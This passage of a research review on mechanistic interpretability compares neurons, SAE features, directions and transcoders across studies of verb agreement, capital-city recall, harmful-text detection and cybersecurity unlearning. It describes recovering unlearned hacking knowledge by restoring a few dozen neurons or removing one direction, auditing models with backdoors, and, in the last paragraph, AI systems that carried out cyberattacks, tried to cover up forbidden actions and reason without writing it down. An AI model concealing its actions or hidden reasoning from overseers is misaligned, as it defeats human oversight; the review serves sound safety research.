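All of these methods need the models to process the same inputs. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) introduces vec2vec, which doesn't. It works on text embeddings, which are single vectors that summarise a whole text for purposes such as search. It learns to translate one encoder's vectors into another's through a common space, using embeddings of different texts from each encoder and no matched pairs.

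In one test, the embedding closest to vec2vec's translated vector was the correct text's 99% of the time. With a naive baseline, the correct text ranked about 4,170th on average. Similarity scores can be misleading, as a second baseline, which uses optimal transport to align the two sets of vectors, shows. For another encoder, its translations had an average cosine similarity of 0.85 to the correct embedding, almost the same as vec2vec's 0.87. But it never ranked the correct text first, while vec2vec did so 95% of the time.

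This is some of the best evidence that different models share more than a rough arrangement, because the method must find the correspondence from the shapes of the two sets. It assumes that the two collections of text are similar enough to have matching shapes. The evidence covers finished embeddings from encoders, not the intermediate layers of a chatbot. Like CKA, the method also doesn't test whether individual units correspond. A translator may rotate and mix the coordinates in any way that works, so it can succeed even if no single neuron or SAE feature has a counterpart.

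### What could carry over

The kind of convergence needed to transfer explanations between models depends on the unit. A neuron's description applies to another model only if that model contains nearly the same neuron, and only a shrinking share of neurons seems to have such a match.

A researcher can match directions across two models even if the models share no axes. If a linear map translates one model's activations into the other's, the researcher can also use it to translate probes and steering vectors. Unless the map is a rotation, the researcher has to translate probes and steering vectors differently, because stretching affects them in opposite ways.

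With a shared SAE, researchers could reuse existing labels for new models, which is the main saving Ognev and colleagues aim for. Weight components are probably the hardest to transfer, because two models can produce similar activations with different weights. Even perfect agreement between activations wouldn't imply that the models' weight components match.

An activation reader trained for one model might work on another if the second model's activations were first translated into the first model's format. Readers already work on fine-tuned copies of the model they were trained for, but translating between unrelated models would introduce errors that would be hard to spot in the reader's descriptions.

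Usama and Chang suggest that in all of these cases, findings about how models process inputs should transfer, but findings about late layers mostly shouldn't. The first part seems too optimistic because their evidence for it is a high CKA, which two models can have without sharing any units and which may partly reflect the architecture.

### What only one model has

A search for shared units also discards any unit that appears in only one model. This is sometimes an advantage, because a neuron that recurs in four model families is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. Dravid and colleagues recommend using recurrence to find interpretable units without choosing concepts in advance.

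Focusing on what models share can be a serious drawback in an audit. A backdoor, a secret word or a habit that comes from a flaw in one company's training data may exist in only one model. Matching neurons across models would leave the ones involved among the unmatched majority, and a similarity score would hide them in an average.

A shared dictionary can exclude a concept that only one model has during training. Suppose that, after scaling, one entry has a strength of 0.3 in one model and 0 in the other three, and another has a strength of 0.1 in all four. The totals are 0.3 and 0.4, so the shared entry has priority, even though the other is much stronger in the one model that uses it. SharedSAE reduces this bias by letting one model choose alone half of the time, but an entry that only one model uses still can't help to reconstruct the others. The shared dictionary loses less than three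 percentage points of explained variance compared with separate SAEs, but that figure isn't enough to tell whether the missing part is noise or a concept that only one model has.

Some researchers use joint dictionaries to find differences between models, which is called model diffing. They train one dictionary on a model and its fine-tuned version, or on two unrelated models, and look for entries that only one model uses. Researchers searching for common units would count these entries as failures.

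## Different units applied to the same behaviour

Most studies so far test one kind of unit at a time, often on different models and tasks, so it is hard to say which unit explains a given behaviour best. A few studies keep the behaviour fixed and change the unit, but their results depend heavily on where the researchers measured and how they ranked the units.

### Neurons and SAE features behind one verb

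A language model that continues "The athlete that the managers like" has to choose "does" over "do", even though the nearest noun is plural. Arora and colleagues used sentences like this to compare units in Llama 3.1 8B. For each kind of unit, they looked for a circuit, a small set of units that accounts for the behaviour. They set everything outside the circuit to its average over the dataset and measured how well the model still chose the verb:

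faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_none) / (m_full − m_none)

Here m is the model's score for the right verb form minus its score for the wrong one. The intact model gives m_full, and a model with every unit set to its average gives m_none. If these are 5 and 1, and the circuit gives 4.6 with all other units at their averages, its faithfulness is (4.6 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.9. The researchers also set only the circuit to its averages and put the resulting m into the same formula to get a measure called completeness. If m falls to 1.4, completeness is 0.1. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Completeness can reveal backup units outside the circuit that produce the same behaviour when the circuit is disabled.

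Circuits became about 100 times smaller when their units were the activations of MLP neurons instead of the coordinates of the MLP block's output, after its second matrix. Earlier comparisons had found that SAE features gave smaller circuits than neurons did, but they had usually used the output coordinates to represent the neurons. Suppose only one neuron is active, with an activation of 2 and an output vector of (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The block's output is then (1, −1, 1, 1). Reproducing this takes one unit in a circuit made of neurons and four in a circuit made of output coordinates. In Llama 3.1 8B, a single neuron can affect 4,096 coordinates.

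Neurons were still somewhat behind SAE features until the researchers also changed the attribution method, which estimates how much each unit matters. The simplest estimate multiplies a unit's value by the output's sensitivity to small changes in that value. It can be badly wrong for larger changes. For example, SiLU(−3) is −0.14 and SiLU(0) is 0, so an input of −3 contributes −0.14 compared with an input of 0. The simple estimate gives +0.26 because the curve slopes downward at −3.

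The usual remedy, Integrated Gradients, averages the sensitivity at several points between the two values. With ten evenly spaced points, it gives −0.06 in this example. The replacement, RelP, writes SiLU(g) as g multiplied by 1/(1 + e^(−g)) and holds the second factor fixed at its actual value, which gives exactly −0.14 in a single pass. It treats attention weights and normalisation similarly. A whole network has many of these functions in sequence, so RelP isn't exact there, but it did better than Integrated Gradients in almost every comparison.

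With RelP, about 100 neurons were enough to control the verb, and about 200 scored nearly perfectly on both measures, matching SAE features. RelP helped SAEs trained on MLP outputs only slightly and didn't help those trained on the residual stream. This removes a reason to prefer SAE features but doesn't give a strong reason to prefer neurons, and another attribution method might change the comparison again. VPD's lead over transcoders was similarly sensitive to the training objective.

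Two hundred is also far fewer than the hundreds of thousands of neurons per token that inneratom-ai found some models need. One reason is that the test covers only the difference between a singular and a plural subject. Units outside the circuit keep their average values, and because the sentences follow a few templates, those averages still supply much of what the sentences have in common.

The connections are much less sparse than the neurons. Starting from the 1,000 most important neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to reach 80% faithfulness. A person could read a list of 200 neurons in an afternoon, but the list doesn't explain how the neurons work together.

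### Dallas, Texas, Austin

The same study also repeated a well-known example from Anthropic, in which Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used cross-layer transcoders to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. In their account, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activate others that make the model name a capital. Together, these pathways lead to "Austin".

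Arora and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct a similar question, traced the answer through its neurons, and found 257 important ones. They picked 23 of these with especially meaningful descriptions, and those 23 neurons fell into the same six groups as the transcoder features.

| Group | Neurons | What some of them respond to |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | The concept in English, in several languages, and Washington, D.C. |
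| State | 6 | The concept in English, in several languages, and statehood |
| Dallas | 2 | Mainly Houston, and various places in Texas |
| Texas | 2 | Texas |
| Say a capital | 4 | Phrases about capitals |
| Say Austin | 3 | In one case, words ending in "un" |

To test each group, they multiplied all its activations by a single number between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups, all except "state". Suppressing the Texas neurons made the model name the capitals of other states. They also varied one "say a capital" neuron across 50 questions of this kind. In most of them, changing this neuron alone could switch the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas". That suggests the model had already computed the state and that the neuron was needed to get from the state to its capital.

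The two accounts are strikingly similar, even though they come from different models and different kinds of unit. But the researchers already knew the six groups from the earlier study when they chose the 23 neurons by hand from 257, after excluding another 12. Another researcher might have sorted the remaining 234 neurons into groups that the feature-based account doesn't include.

The two accounts also leave out different things. Neither neuron in the Dallas group is specifically about Dallas, so the city can be identified only from a combination of broader or neighbouring concepts, as Shone and Dunlap found for facts in general. A reader of the neuron circuit has to combine these concepts. A transcoder feature can represent the combination directly, which makes the diagram easier to read, but transcoders only approximate the model, and whatever they fail to reconstruct is left in unexplained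 error terms.

Both methods hold the attention weights fixed while tracing, so they can follow information about Dallas once an attention head has moved it, but they don't explain why the head attended to "Dallas" rather than another word.

### Neurons against trained detectors and steering vectors

A circuit describes one answer to one prompt, but safety researchers more often want to detect a kind of text or change a kind of behaviour, and they already have trained tools for both. In the second part of their study, Shone and Dunlap compared these tools with neurons that needed no further training. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search picked the neurons, using the passages that activate them most, their automated descriptions, and the words that the J-lens finds in their output vectors.

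The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering with the neurons' output vectors worked about as well as trained methods.

The difference between the two results makes sense because a classifier can use its labels to combine thousands of activations and cancel out misleading signals in individual ones. Steering requires only a vector that pushes in a suitable direction, and Braun's experiments on steering vectors showed that very different vectors can work about equally well. Matching a trained steering vector is therefore useful in practice but weak evidence that neurons are the natural unit of the behaviour. The main advantage of using neurons is that nobody has to collect labels first.

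Comparing each neuron before and after fine-tuning also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. The test models included some with backdoors and some that had learned broad misbehaviour from narrow training.

Shone and Dunlap then used neurons to study unlearning, which is training meant to remove dangerous knowledge. They studied public models that other researchers had trained to forget cybersecurity facts. The figures here come from a news report on the study, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026). On a multiple-choice test with 1,987 questions, some of these models scored close to 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options. But when Shone and Dunlap removed the answer letters and compared the probabilities of the answers themselves, 14 of the 23 models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

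The best unit for undoing unlearning depended on the unlearning method. In several models, restoring a few dozen of roughly 460,000 neurons to their earlier state brought some of the suppressed answers back to first place. For K-FADE and CUT, a single direction was enough. Unlearning had shifted the models' activations along that direction on cybersecurity questions, and removing the shift raised the share of correct answers ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%.

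Four other methods seemed to let the model work out the answer and then suppress it near the output. They did this by strengthening a group of neurons that are active on all text, by a factor of 3 to 50 in most cases and by a factor of hundreds in one. Someone who had tried only one kind of unit would have explained some of the models convincingly and others poorly.

Behavioural tests alone had already raised the suspicion that unlearning hides knowledge rather than removing it. In a 2024 experiment described by 凤凰网, Deeb and Roger fine-tuned "unlearned" models on some of the removed facts, then tested them on other removed facts that couldn't be inferred from the first set. Accuracy returned to 88% of its original level. The experiment didn't require choosing a basic unit, but it couldn't show how the models had hidden the facts.

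### Why neurons do worse in older vision models

*Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) compared neurons with units from learned dictionaries in two image classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16. In three online experiments with 481 participants, people looked at the images that most strongly activated a unit, and had to recognise what the images had in common and find the same pattern in new ones. They did this more reliably for dictionary units than for neurons, and the gap was larger in deeper layers.

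The choice of unit also affected how the two networks compared. ResNet50 appeared more interpretable than VGG16 only when the researchers used dictionaries rather than neurons. They attribute this to the greater superposition they found in ResNet50.

Units can be more useful than neurons without coming from a learned dictionary. In *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025) compared neurons with principal components in AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The first principal component is the direction along which activations vary most, and each later one is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to those before it. The most important components gave more complete explanations than the most important neurons, and people in a user study found the components easier to understand.

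Part of this advantage was guaranteed, because no other set of equally many directions can explain more variance than the leading principal components. The user study and the finding that the components strongly affect what the network does are better evidence, but neither result requires superposition. A layer's principal components are all at right angles and can't outnumber its dimensions, so they can't give every concept its own direction when there are more concepts than dimensions, as in the first section's triangle example. Their success suggests only that AlexNet's concepts don't line up with individual neurons.

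These findings seem to conflict with recent work on language models, where short descriptions predict neurons' activations well. Weak activations can't fully explain this. Neurons in language models look worst when a test includes weak activations, but Colin and colleagues selected the strongest ones and neurons still did worse.

The age of the networks is a more likely reason. AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNet50 date from 2012 to 2015, as does Inception v1, whose last layer became easy to interpret only when Cammarata retrained it with newer architectural improvements. He explains that flaws in the architecture had overloaded the later layers. This explanation also predicts that neurons get worse with depth, as they did in the experiments, but superposition would predict the same if deeper layers have more concepts to store. Repeating the experiments on his retrained networks would help decide between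 the two.

What researchers call a neuron also varies. ResNet50 adds the output of each block to a running sum, as a transformer does. Neurons taken from that sum are in some ways more like coordinates of the residual stream than MLP neurons, though the ReLU that ResNet50 applies after each addition gives its axes some meaning. This might partly explain why ResNet50's neurons did worse than we would expect from its dictionaries.

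The studies also used different tests. Colin and colleagues asked whether people could see a common pattern in a set of images, while Tigges and colleagues asked whether the network handles a neuron's inputs in the same way. A neuron that responds to both the *Titanic* and steam engines might pass the second test but fail the first. Until someone applies the same test to old and new networks of both kinds, the results don't show that vision itself makes neurons harder to understand.

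### What a successful intervention establishes

In nearly all of these studies, the strongest evidence is an intervention that changes the model's behaviour as predicted. This shows that the unit matters, but it doesn't rule out another way of dividing the network that would work just as well.

Suppose two neurons together encode the information that the state is Texas. One adds (1, 0) to the residual stream and the other adds (0, 1), for a total of (1, 1). A researcher who studies neurons switches both off, while one who studies directions removes the component along (0.71, 0.71). Both interventions reduce (1, 1) to (0, 0), so everything the model computes afterwards is identical, and no measurement of the output can distinguish them. Both researchers see the model lose the information about Texas, and both consider their unit confirmed.

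The two accounts give different predictions only on inputs where one neuron is active without the other. The stream is then (1, 0). Switching the active neuron off gives (0, 0), but removing the direction leaves (0.5, −0.5). If the dataset contains no such inputs, we can't use it to tell which unit is right.

Joshi and colleagues describe this problem in terms of identifiability. The explanations that agree with all the available evidence form an equivalence class, and that evidence cannot show which of them is right. They compare this to having two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look, feel and weigh the same and can be told apart only with a magnet. Similarly, texts in which sentiment and topic always change together cannot show whether a model stores the two separately.

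Joshi and colleagues also distinguish three levels of claim, using refusal as the example. The first is that refusal can be decoded from the model's activations, and the second is that changing those activations affects refusal under the conditions tested. Neither result establishes that the researcher has found the only mechanism for refusal, or that the effect would hold for a new jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round safety training). The third level concerns a single past case, such as which change would have made the model refuse a particular harmful request. Supporting such a claim requires knowing how the same run would have gone with that change. Joshi and colleagues argue that explanations often contain claims at the third level but are supported by evidence from the first two.

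Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, draw on neuroscience, which has faced this problem for decades. When researchers briefly silence one brain region in zebra finches, the birds' song immediately breaks down. If they permanently destroy the region instead, the song is disrupted but later recovers. The sudden change also disturbs other regions that depend on this one, so the immediate effect exaggerates its role. Researchers can make the opposite error with language models. When they switch off an attention head, later components partly compensate, by an amount that varies with the input, so the head seems less important than it is.

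Hu and colleagues therefore separate causal relevance from causal role. An intervention can show that a component is relevant, but many roles may fit the same effect. They advise researchers to specify what operation a component performs and predict which other quantities should change and which should stay the same. The "say a capital" neuron passed part of such a test, because suppressing it often made the model answer with the state instead. A stricter test would check that the model can still name the state Dallas is in when the neuron is suppressed.

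They also advise treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis. A researcher who finds a selective neuron should check whether the rest of the layer carries the same information. In the prefrontal cortex, for example, researchers can still tell which task an animal is doing from the combined activity of many cells, even after excluding every cell that is selective on its own. A researcher who starts with a pattern across many neurons should check whether a few of them carry the same information.

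Some explanations may hold at one level even if there is no unique set of units below it. Hu and colleagues cite work in which a model's algorithm stays fairly consistent during training and across model sizes, while the components that carry it out change. The capitals example fits this pattern, since both accounts include the step from city to state to capital, but only one includes the list of 23 neurons. However, a more abstract account isn't necessarily more reliable, because a sufficiently flexible map can match a network to almost any algorithm.

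### The network's own parts or the right tool for the job

Some researchers have responded to this uncertainty by continuing to look for parts that belong to the network itself. Tigges and colleagues want to study a model "on its own terms rather than through a learned proxy". Arora and colleagues think it prudent to explain as much as possible with neurons before adding a dictionary, since nobody yet knows what properties the true features have. VPD has a similar goal but divides the network's weights into parts.

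The case for this approach is strongest when nobody knows what to look for, because someone who understood all of a network's parts would be more likely to notice a danger nobody had imagined. Neurons and weights are also what the model runs, so using them as units leaves no reconstruction error that could hide a mechanism. But they may not be the right parts for explaining the model, and the argument from interventions makes it hard to know when the search has succeeded.

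Other researchers choose the unit to suit the task. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), by Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and other members of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes the team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific problems and measuring progress by experiment. On this view, the unlearning results are not a problem, because a researcher can use neurons for one model and a direction for another, and can prefer a trained classifier whenever labels are available.

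The weakness of the pragmatic approach is that a method can succeed on a test and still fail in the situations that matter. Joshi and colleagues don't reject the approach, but they argue that researchers who adopt it still need to say when a method that works on a benchmark should keep working elsewhere. For example, if a detector relies on a topic that usually accompanies harmful requests, it will pass the test but fail on a harmful request about something else. To predict that failure, researchers need to know something about what the detector responds to, so they have to return to some of the questions about mechanism that they set aside when they took the pragmatic approach.

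Anthropic's interpretability team has also moved towards choosing by purpose. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team used to aim mainly to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. Over the past year, it has shifted towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. The statement carries more weight because the same team did much to establish SAEs and transcoders as standard tools.

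Lindsey's reasons are mostly about urgency. Models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, so reading a model's written reasoning may become a less reliable way to catch problems. AI systems have also carried out cyberattacks on real targets and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what led to these incidents. These are good reasons not to wait for a complete decomposition, but they aren't evidence that one is impossible. The team also continues basic research on how models think and generalise, at levels of abstraction other than the individual component.
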